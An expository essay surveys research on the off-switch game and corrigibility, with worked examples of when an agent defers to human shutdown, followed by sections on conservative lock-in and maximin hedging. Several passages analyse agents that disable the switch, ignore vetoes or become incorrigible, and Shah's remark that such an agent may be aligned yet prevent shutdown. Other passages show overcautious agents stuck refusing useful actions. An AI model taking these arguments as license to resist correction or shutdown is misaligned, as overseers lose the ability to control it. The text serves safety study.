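Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent that can let a person stop it. A robot is considering an act $a$. The person knows the act's value to them, $U_a$, but the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields $U_a$. This stands for any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch.
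- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields $U_a$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A person who makes no mistakes allows the act when $U_a$ is positive and stops it when $U_a$ is negative. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\big).$$

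On the left, the choice can depend on the true value of the act. On the right, the robot has to choose without knowing it. The difference between the two sides is the robot's incentive to wait:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U_a,0)]\big\}.$$

The first term is what the robot would lose by always switching itself off, and the second is what it would lose by always acting. If the act could be either good or bad, both terms are positive, so even a robot that is 99% sure the act is good should wait, provided it loses nothing by waiting.

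Deferring therefore lets the robot learn whether $U_a$ is positive, though it takes some time and some of the person's attention. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this is an instance of the theorem that information has non-negative value. Deferring helps because the person's decision depends on $U_a$. If lightning were just as likely to hit the switch whether the act was good or bad, the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of acting and switching itself off.

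### How reliable the person has to be

Suppose an act is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Deferring to a faultless person is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the person stops the act when it is bad. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, deferring is worth

$$0.75(1-e)\times 4 - 0.25\,e\times 4 = 3 - 4e.$$

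This falls below 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.25. At that error rate, a vetoed act is equally likely to be good or bad, and at higher rates it is more likely to be good. Since the stakes are equal here, the decision should go to whoever is right more often, and the agent is right 75% of the time if it always acts. Larger potential harm makes deferring more attractive. If a bad act were worth −8, acting would be worth 1 and deferring $3 - 5e$, so the agent should defer if the person's error rate is below 40%.

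*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows a different error rate for each kind of mistake. If the person wrongly blocks a good act with probability $e_1$ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability $e_2$, deferring in the ±4 case is worth $3 - 3e_1 - e_2$. A supervisor who catches every bad act but blocks more than a third of the good ones is therefore worse than no supervisor, while one who approves everything makes no difference to the expected value. The analysis needs only five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

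People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the act with probability $\pi(U_a) = 1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, so that errors are common only when $U_a$ is near zero. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

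where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if those interventions were random. The first is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's approval depends more strongly on the act's value. A car taking a toddler to preschool is nearly certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

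A designer could try to guarantee deference by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the ±4 case, an agent that believes the odds are even defers whenever the person's error rate is below 50%. If the action really has a 75% chance of being worth +4 and the person errs 40% of the time, acting directly is worth 2 on average and deferring is worth 1.4, so the designer gives up 0.6 per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

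Too little uncertainty has the opposite effect and can stop an agent from deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let a robot learn a simulated person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons before deciding whether to defer. Over 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its most likely estimate never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did, and the quality of the approximation made fairly little difference. That the first robot never deferred follows from the set-up, since an agent that treats its guess as certain expects an imperfect person only to add mistakes. If deferring also carries a penalty, such an agent won't defer even to a person who never makes mistakes.

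Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who can't rank two options because their values are too close. The value of deferring is then a range, minus a small penalty for the person's indecision. An uncertain agent could defer only when the bottom of this range is at least as good as its best alternative, or whenever the top is. The second rule leads to more deference, but the off-switch game gives no reason to prefer it, so the designer has to choose.

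### Deferring is not the same as listening

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of human error can make deferring worse than acting. In one example, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice now or let her decide. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking now is worth 40. If Alice never errs, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, which is less than 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

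This doesn't contradict the theorem about information. Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself, though with a 2% error rate it would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer, and the theorem doesn't show that giving up an option is harmless.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore a veto that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to make an agent safe without requiring designers to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. The consequences could also be permanent, as in an example Neth borrows from Stuart Russell, where a plan to stop climate change turns the sky orange. An agent that is confident in the plan, and slightly doubtful that it will understand people's objections, may go ahead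 without asking.

Attitudes to risk can change the result too. Neth points out that risk-weighted agents and agents with sets of probabilities sometimes avoid free information, and so may not defer. But risk weighting can also make an agent more willing to defer. Under the risk-weighted rule that squares probabilities, the agent in the ±4 case prefers to act only once the error rate exceeds about 30%, compared with 25% under expected reward. If the act is equally likely to be good or bad, however, the same rule makes the agent switch itself off without asking once the error rate exceeds about 18%, while an agent that maximises expected reward would defer up to 50%. Here risk aversion deprives the principal of some useful work, but it doesn't make the agent resist shutdown.

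Neth adds that an agent may doubt whether it will update correctly on what it hears, since exact updating is often too hard to compute. Such an agent can have reason to refuse even free information. It is unclear how often this would matter in practice, and Neth leaves it to defenders of the approach to show that failures would be rare.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows exactly what the act would do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

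| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user makes no mistakes in either case, but doesn't know whether the code is legacy or modern unless the assistant's behaviour reveals it.

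If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user would approve only the two good combinations. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the assistant can pass on everything it observes. But improving communication only partly can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, telling the user the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average from 1 to 4/3 but makes the best assistant defer less often. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect. A designer therefore can't assume that better-informed users will get a more deferential assistant, even if they get better results.

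Their model has a single round, and the agent loses nothing by asking for feedback. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) finds that a small change to either assumption, or to the assumption that the person is rational, can produce an agent that isn't *corrigible*, meaning that it doesn't reliably let people correct it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that are corrigible individually remain so together. If each agent expects another to act without consulting anyone, waiting for approval may mean losing the opportunity. In the ±4 case, suppose a rival would take the opportunity with probability $q$ and leave nothing. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is then worth $3(1-q)$. If $q$ is greater than 1/3, this is less than the value of acting immediately.

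### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn. This objection is called the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to Russell's group at Berkeley, and illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. Asking people could change the colour it uses, but it would still fill the universe with paperclips.

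The problem can start before the agent has finished learning. Suppose the agent in the ±4 case can read the user's old messages, which indicate the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the messages favour the act, the probability that the act is good rises from 75% to about 98%. A veto from a person who is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the messages, lowers it only to about 86%, so the agent would prefer to go ahead. It would have accepted the same veto before reading the messages.

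If the agent foresees this, it may also prefer to disable the switch first. Reading the messages and then deciding alone is worth 3 − 4 × 0.05 = 2.8, while deferring to the person now is worth 3 − 4 × 0.1 = 2.6. Option value can therefore work against human control, because an agent can't use later evidence once it has been switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their result is limited because it treats the person at the switch as the only source of information about the objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other sources of information are available and how well calibrated the agent is.

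Preventing the agent from learning wouldn't help. If nothing people do provides evidence about the intended reward, pressing the switch provides none either. The agent would maximise the average reward across its hypotheses, as in the mean-reward result.

Michael Cohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2019), argues from the same result that what makes an agent cautious is expected information gain, not uncertainty itself. This gain is the KL divergence that the agent expects between its beliefs $m$ steps from now and its present ones:

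$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{t+m}\,\|\,P_t)\big].$$

Cohen adds that this quantity falls to zero "pretty fast" as an agent follows its policy. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit, not the speed. Cohen answered that the total expected gain over all time is probably finite, which would force the quantity to shrink.

Expected information gain is a better guide than uncertainty to whether the agent should wait, but it also counts answers that wouldn't change what the agent does, such as the user's favourite cover colour. The agent's reason to wait is the expected improvement in its decision, which option value measures.

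Shah agreed with Cohen's main point, and said that people talk about uncertainty because it describes the change to the code, which replaces a single reward function with a distribution over reward functions. But Shah didn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection. If the agent's hypotheses include the true reward function and it interprets the evidence correctly, maximising expected reward seems fine, even if the agent then prevents people from shutting it down and so is aligned but not corrigible. Shah's own doubts are about whether those two conditions hold, since it seems hard to write a distribution that is sure to include the true reward function, and designers can choose the wrong rule for turning observations into evidence about a reward function.

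Cohen thought the second difficulty might be manageable, but noted that the agent would need a good grasp of the true reward function before it stopped learning. Shah thought a weaker condition would be enough, since a household robot can be useful without finding the best possible cleaning schedule. So the disagreement is mostly about how far designers can trust the hypotheses. If designers can trust them, an agent that has finished learning doesn't need an off switch. Otherwise, designers need the switch most when the agent is confident, which is also when its uncertainty gives it the least reason not to disable the switch.

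### Wrong models and built-in obedience

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes the hypotheses wrong. A person can recommend a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky act is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI system believes the risky act is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

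The faulty system is still uncertain about $\theta$, but the risky act looks better than the safe one under both values. No order from the person can change its decision, and a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the system expects no gain from obeying it. In 5% of cases the system has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the system, whatever instructions they gave it.

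Carey then considers a system whose code forces it to shut down when told to. The person can ask for the safe act and shut the system down if it starts the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it works only if the faulty system can't avoid the state in which the button operates, because it will avoid that state if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct system shut itself down at once. If the reward exactly compensates the system for shutting down, its behaviour depends on details such as whether avoiding the button slightly raises or lowers its total reward.

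The example is deliberately simple, and nobody knows how common such errors would be. But people keep an off switch for when other precautions fail, and an incentive to obey that depends on a correct reward model may disappear in those cases. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys a person with one that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences. In the paper's repeated game, the person orders an action at each step, and the robot uses the orders to estimate those preferences. If the robot's model is correct, acting on the estimate does at least as well as always obeying, and strictly better if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

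The effect of a wrong model depends on whether it has too few features or too many. A robot whose model lacks a feature the person cares about obeys too rarely, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. It never follows an order that isn't the best choice under any reward function it can represent. An agent that knows only H1 and H2 would likewise treat the auditor's request for a short text with full sources as a mistake. A robot whose model has irrelevant extra features obeys too often at first, but eventually gets the full benefit of acting on its own judgement.

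Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first several orders even when its model favors a different action, and checks whether the model, given each order alone, would have chosen what was ordered. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In experiments with simulated, noisily rational people, a test with ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey warns that a check for one type of error leaves an agent incorrigible with respect to the others.

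Some later proposals don't rely on uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first, preserving people's access to the switch second, and the task last. Ranking access to the switch above the task addresses Carey's problem of systems that avoid the button, though someone still has to specify or train those objectives correctly.

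Always deferring loses some reward, but the loss can be small. With a 2% error rate, Rob would lose about 0.3 out of 40 by accepting Alice's veto every time. Accepting that loss is sensible when the agent might otherwise be confidently wrong about something it can't undo. It is much harder to justify for frequent, reversible decisions, where the agent can act first and let the person correct the few mistakes.

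## How hedging locks in cautious but wrong behaviour

Suppose the agent in the original report example writes the combined report every week. A user who wants a short summary reads the first page, a user who wants the full technical report skips it, and both reply "thanks". The agent can't tell from the reply which user it has, so it keeps writing the combined report, which scores 4 points less each week than the right document would. This is *conservative lock-in*, where a cautious policy is wrong and prevents the agent from getting the evidence that would correct it. If the user complained about the extra pages, the policy would still have been wrong, but the agent could have corrected it.

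### One hypothesis with a veto

An agent has 100 reward hypotheses and can either go or stay. Staying scores 0 under all of them. Going scores 100 under 99 of them and −1 under the last. An agent using maximin compares the worst score for each option, −1 for going and 0 for staying, and stays. It gives up 100 points under 99 hypotheses to avoid losing one point under the other.

A maximin agent won't pay to find out which hypothesis is true, either. A perfect answer would let it go under the 99 hypotheses and stay under the last, so its worst score would be 0. But staying without asking already has a worst score of 0, so the answer is worth nothing to this agent. In general, the most a maximin agent would give up for a perfect answer is

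$$\min_i \max_\pi V_{r_i}(\pi) - \max_\pi \min_i V_{r_i}(\pi).$$

In the original report example, asking raises the worst-case score from 6 to 10, so a maximin agent might well ask. In the three-hypothesis case, where the user may want slides, no document scores above −11 under H3, and the short summary already scores −11. Asking can't improve the worst case, so the agent writes the short summary without asking, although nine users in ten want the full report. The same happens whenever the cautious option gets its lowest score under a hypothesis where no other option scores higher.

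*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves a similar result for a policymaker who has noisy data about a new policy. If the status quo has its worst outcome in a situation where it is still the better choice, then keeping it regardless of the data is a maximin rule. In the paper's main example, the policymaker has to extrapolate to a new country from estimates of the policy's effect in other countries. A maximin policymaker there never adopts the policy, however large the estimated benefits.

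The example with 100 hypotheses shows why. Suppose the agent can get an answer that is right 99.9% of the time. If it follows the answer, under the last hypothesis it goes by mistake one time in a thousand and scores −0.001 on average. That is below 0, so a maximin agent ignores the answer even if asking for it doesn't lower its score. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace this complaint about maximin to Savage in 1951.

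Neither going nor staying is better under every hypothesis, and Manski (2019) argues in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that there is no clearly best way to choose between such options. But the size of the possible loss affects some decision rules much more than others. The table compares a loss of 1 under the last hypothesis with a loss of 10,000. For expected reward, each hypothesis has a probability of 1%. For minimax regret, the agent may randomise.

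| Rule | Choice if the loss is 1 | Most it would pay for a perfect answer | Choice if the loss is 10,000 | Most it would pay for a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Go | 0.01 | Stay | 99 |
| Maximin | Stay | 0 | Stay | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Go 99% of the time | 0.99 | Go 1% of the time | 99 |

When the possible loss is 1, an answer is worth little because going is almost always right. When it is 10,000, staying is a reasonable precaution, and an answer would let the agent go in 99 cases out of 100. A maximin agent's refusal to give up any reward for an answer therefore does the most damage when the possible loss is large.

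Adding hypotheses makes an agent less likely to leave out the intended reward, but under maximin, a new hypothesis that scores an action badly can stop the agent from taking it. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the extreme case, in which every action could plausibly end badly and the agent can't act at all. More data helps if it rules out hypotheses that predict harm from actions that have turned out fine. Using inaction as the zero point makes it more likely that a single hypothesis will block an action.

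### When the cautious choice teaches nothing

An agent can also get stuck while maximising expected reward. Economists found this in *bandit problems*, where someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, as with a row of slot machines. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can choose from a finite set of prices but doesn't know how demand depends on price. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find out. Later authors called this *incomplete learning*.

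The best policy can stop testing before it finds the truth because learning costs the seller money now and pays off later, when the seller values the money less. A patient agent therefore has more reason to keep testing. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that one standard rule, the Gittins index, leads to incomplete learning only if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

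An agent that considers only its next decision can get stuck much more easily. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, work through a case with two hypotheses about demand. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ if demand is steep and $0.8 - 0.3p$ if it is flat.

| | Steep demand | Flat demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Average revenue per customer at the best price | 0.544 | 0.533 |
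| Average revenue per customer at a price of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a sale at a price of 1 | 50% | 50% |

A price of 1 is a good hedge, since it loses only 8% of the best revenue if demand is steep and 6% if it is flat. But at that price the chance of a sale is the same under both hypotheses, so the seller can't learn which is true, however many sales there are. When the seller gives flat demand a probability of 2/3, the price with the highest expected revenue is 1, so a seller who starts with that belief and maximizes expected revenue keeps charging 1 and never changes the belief.

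Sellers who start elsewhere can drift into the same trap. Suppose a seller starts at even odds, always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, and updates by Bayes' rule after each one. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both demand curves are straight lines, as they are here, the probability of flat demand can approach 2/3 but never cross it. If demand really is flat, the seller is therefore certain to end up at 2/3. If demand is steep, the probability either falls to zero, which is correct, or gets stuck at 2/3 with some chance $x$. The seller's final belief must equal the starting belief on average, so

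$$\tfrac12 = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot x\cdot\tfrac23,$$

which gives $x = 1/2$. Overall, the seller fails to learn the truth three times out of four.

Some compromises still let the agent learn. In a second example, where demand is curved, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns quickly without trying to. Likewise, an agent could safely start with the combined report if the two kinds of user reacted to it differently.

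A few unlucky trials can lock an agent into the worse option even if it never compromises between hypotheses. Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, but the agent knows only the first figure. It tries the new option twice and drops it if the average is below one half. It will then drop the better option if both trials fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. A more cautious agent might also subtract something from the average because it has seen only two trials. A single failure is then enough to make it drop the better option, and the probability of at least one failure is 64%. The error persists because the agent collects no more evidence about an option it has dropped, whereas it would keep using an option it overrated and discover the mistake.

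In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for customers who choose one after another between two products. Each customer sees every earlier result, but none tries a product for the benefit of later customers. There is always some chance that nearly all of them choose the worse product, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to their number. The paper derives a similar minimum chance of failure for neutral customers and for customers with any degree of pessimism. A small share of strong optimists greatly reduces the loss, because everyone else learns from their results.

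*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports later work showing that a learner that never explores typically has a positive chance of failure when it has a few separate options. The main exceptions involve decisions that vary a lot from one occasion to the next, and they require strong assumptions about how rewards depend on the circumstances. An agent with varied tasks might therefore escape lock-in by accident, but one that writes the same weekly report probably won't.

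### Keeping every hypothesis alive

To guard against overconfidence, a designer might set a minimum probability for every hypothesis. This floor can stop the agent from acting on the evidence it receives. In the original report example, the combined report is the best choice as long as both hypotheses have a probability above 20%. With a floor of 25%, the agent would always write the combined report, even if the user said every week that they wanted a summary.

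A lower floor does no harm in that example, but it can when the stakes differ between hypotheses. If every score under H2 is ten times as large, the short summary beats the combined report only when H2 has a probability below about 2.4%, so a floor of 3% keeps the agent hedging.

The loss is also permanent for an agent that picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best policy for it. With a 5% floor on the wrong hypothesis's probability, the agent writes a long report for one summary reader in twenty. Each mistake loses 20 points, so the average loss is 1 point per report and the total grows in proportion to the number of reports. Without the floor, the mistakes would become rarer as evidence accumulated.

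A floor is useful if the user's wishes can change. Suppose each answer multiplies or divides the odds by nine. An agent that has reached odds of 3.5 billion to one needs eleven contrary answers before it favours the other hypothesis, while an agent with a 1% floor needs three. A designer could get some of this benefit with less downside by restoring the lost probability only when answers start to look surprising. The designer could also keep the unlikely hypotheses for judging how bad a mistake would be, but leave them out of the agent's everyday decisions.

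### A small loss on every task

Even a good hedge can add up to a large loss when the agent repeats it. Suppose asking a question lowers the score by 5, and a perfect answer would raise the score of each weekly report by 4. An agent that considers each report separately never asks, because it counts only the first use of the answer. After a year, it has given up 208 points to avoid losing 5.

An agent without memory can suffer the same loss even if it reasons correctly. If it forgets the answer before the next report, each answer really is worth only 4, so hedging is the best choice every week. This agent needs a place to store the answer, and a different decision rule wouldn't help.

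### Caution and questions in inverse reward design

The lava robot would also avoid a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* uses simulations to test cautious planning combined with such questions. A robot moves around 12-by-12 grids whose cells have numerical features, and has to learn how much each feature matters. Each query offers several candidate reward functions, and for each map in a batch, a simulated person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour on that map.

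Asking about several maps at once made the queries much more informative. With ten maps in a batch, the robot identified the intended reward after one query, which required ten separate answers. With five maps in a batch, it needed 15 answers if it asked one query per batch and 30 if it asked several queries about the same batch. An earlier method that asked about a single map came close to the best behaviour after about 50 queries, but never fully identified the reward.

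The experiment also compared a cautious planner with one that maximised expected reward. While the robot was unsure of the reward function, the cautious planner chose very safe routes that collected much less reward, and its stronger settings kept the robot close to its starting point. The loss shrank abruptly once the answers had nearly identified the reward function, which was also when the other planner's behaviour became optimal. Of the four cautious settings, a mild variance penalty worked best.

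Caution didn't lock this robot in, probably because the questions didn't depend on where it went. The simulated person answered questions about whole maps, including the cells the robot avoided. A robot that learned only from the cells it visited might never have found out that the others were safe. The answers also came from a program that knew the intended reward. A real person would have the harder task of judging, separately for each map, the behaviour that each candidate reward function produces.

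The paper uses the term *blindness to success* for a cautious planner's tendency to ignore its goal and stay in safe states. It also describes a more dangerous form, in which the agent prefers a harmful act because its outcome is certain. A variance penalty with a weight of 1 can cause this. An act with an average score of 10 and a variance of 16 is then valued at 10 − 16 = −6, so the agent prefers an act with a guaranteed score of −5.

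### Regret, tests and expiry dates

Replacing maximin with minimax regret means that one hypothesis can no longer veto an action so easily in the example with 100 hypotheses. But minimax regret assumes that the hypotheses share a unit, and it can make the agent too bold instead of too cautious. If going scores a million under one hypothesis and −100 under the other 99, an agent that follows minimax regret goes almost every time, even when the evidence makes that one hypothesis extremely unlikely. *Starting Small* (2024) notes that minimax regret can also produce undesirable rules that ignore the data.

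When the data provide little evidence on whether a new policy helps, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many minimax-regret rules in the class of problems they study. They recommend the one that randomises least, which gives the policy to a randomly chosen share of the population only when the estimated benefit is close to zero. Giving the policy to only some people is also an experiment whose results could end the need to hedge, though the paper's analysis doesn't include this advantage.

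An agent can also schedule tests. Harrison and colleagues give their seller two ways to avoid the trap at a price of 1. Over 2,000 customers, a seller who always charged 1 would lose about as much profit as a fully informed seller would earn, on average, from 144 customers.

- The seller can stay at least 0.2 away from the uninformative price. The total loss then levels off at about 7 units, even after 10,000 customers.
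- The seller can charge the usual price unless the probability of flat demand comes within 0.3 of 2/3, and in that case charge a test price of 0.5. The loss over 2,000 customers is then about 4 units.

Both methods require the seller to know where the trap is, and the second is much less effective if the seller chooses a poor test price. The first method has no obvious extension beyond two hypotheses, but the second suggests a more general rule of running a test whenever learning slows down.

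An expiry date on the cautious default would do the same for an agent that can ask questions. The agent hedges for a fixed number of tasks and then has to ask before it continues. That number can be set without guessing how long the user will stay. Suppose asking a question lowers the score by 10 and each combined report lowers it by 4. The agent can hedge as long as its total loss from hedging is no more than 10, so it writes two combined reports and asks before the third. If the user leaves after two reports, the agent has lost 8 and never had to ask. If the user leaves after the third, the agent has lost 8 + 10 = 18, when asking at the start would have lost only 10.

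This is the *ski-rental problem* from computer science, in which a skier must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. The rule never loses more than twice as much as asking at once or never asking, whichever turns out to be better in hindsight. It assumes the answer is reliable and stays true. An agent with a good estimate of how long the user will stay can do better by calculating the value of the answer directly.

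If the default simply lapses at its expiry date, an agent that has been avoiding a dangerous act becomes free to try it because nobody replied. For acts that can't be undone, the expiry date should instead trigger a question or a review, and the agent should stay cautious until someone answers.

### Letting a mentor explore

Some tests are too dangerous for the agent to run itself. Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent can learn from what happens while the mentor acts. In the long run, it performs about as well as the mentor or better, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent needs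 more observations before it starts acting and is probably less likely to surpass the mentor. He isn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is also possible. Once it is used to earning high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and considers a scheme that would raise this to 1. If $L$ is 99 and a failure would be permanent, the agent rejects the scheme unless the chance of failure is below 0.1%.

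Left alone, such an agent could easily lock in cautious but wrong behaviour. The design therefore gives control to a mentor whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times. At step $t$, a random handover begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats every mentor it consults often enough, except on a vanishing share of steps. They also prove a safety result. If a short program can detect some kind of event, the agent's own planning won't cause it unless a mentor has caused it before.

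The mentor's share of control falls slowly, however. With a discount factor of 0.9, random handovers put the mentor in control roughly 56% of the time around step 1,000, 19% around step one million and 3% around step one billion. This is practical if the mentor is another program, but not if it is a person. The proofs also assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and the ideal agent they describe cannot be computed exactly.

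A mentor only has to know some safe way to act, which is easier than recognising every catastrophe. But the safety result offers little protection if the mentors are careless, and the performance result guarantees no more than the best mentor achieves. If every mentor avoids the pot of gold, the agent may avoid it forever.

### When lock-in is the smaller risk

Lock-in can be worth accepting when the alternative is an irreversible mistake. If a person releases an overcautious agent after a month, only a month's reward is lost, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a theoretical result about agents that explore enough to guarantee strong long-run performance. That much exploration destroys them in any environment that is even slightly difficult and dangerous. Cohen concludes that an agent should leave exploration to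 a person or some other trusted party.

Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step on a safe route and would earn 1 per step on a shortcut, with a discount factor of 0.99. The safe route is worth 90 in total. The shortcut is worth 100 unless it is disastrous, in which case taking it scores −1,000. If $p$ is the probability of disaster, trying the shortcut is worth $100(1-p) - 1000p$, which exceeds 90 only if $p$ is below about 0.9%. Few agents could estimate such a small probability well enough to justify the attempt, so a robot that never tries the shortcut gives up at most 10 points for good protection against disaster.

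The argument is weaker when caution also does permanent harm. If a doctor withholds a treatment until its benefits are certain, the patient may die, and an agent that waits for approval may miss a deadline that can't be extended. In such cases, the agent needs to score doing nothing realistically under each hypothesis, as it would any other act, because a default score of zero leaves out the harm.

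Even where the argument against trying an act is strong, it doesn't count against asking about the act. If the shortcut has a 5% chance of being disastrous, trying it has an expected value of 45, compared with 90 for the safe route. But a reliable answer from someone who knows the area would raise the robot's expected total to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 90 = 99.5. The robot should therefore stay on the safe route for now, but be willing to give up as much as 9.5 points to find out whether the shortcut is safe.
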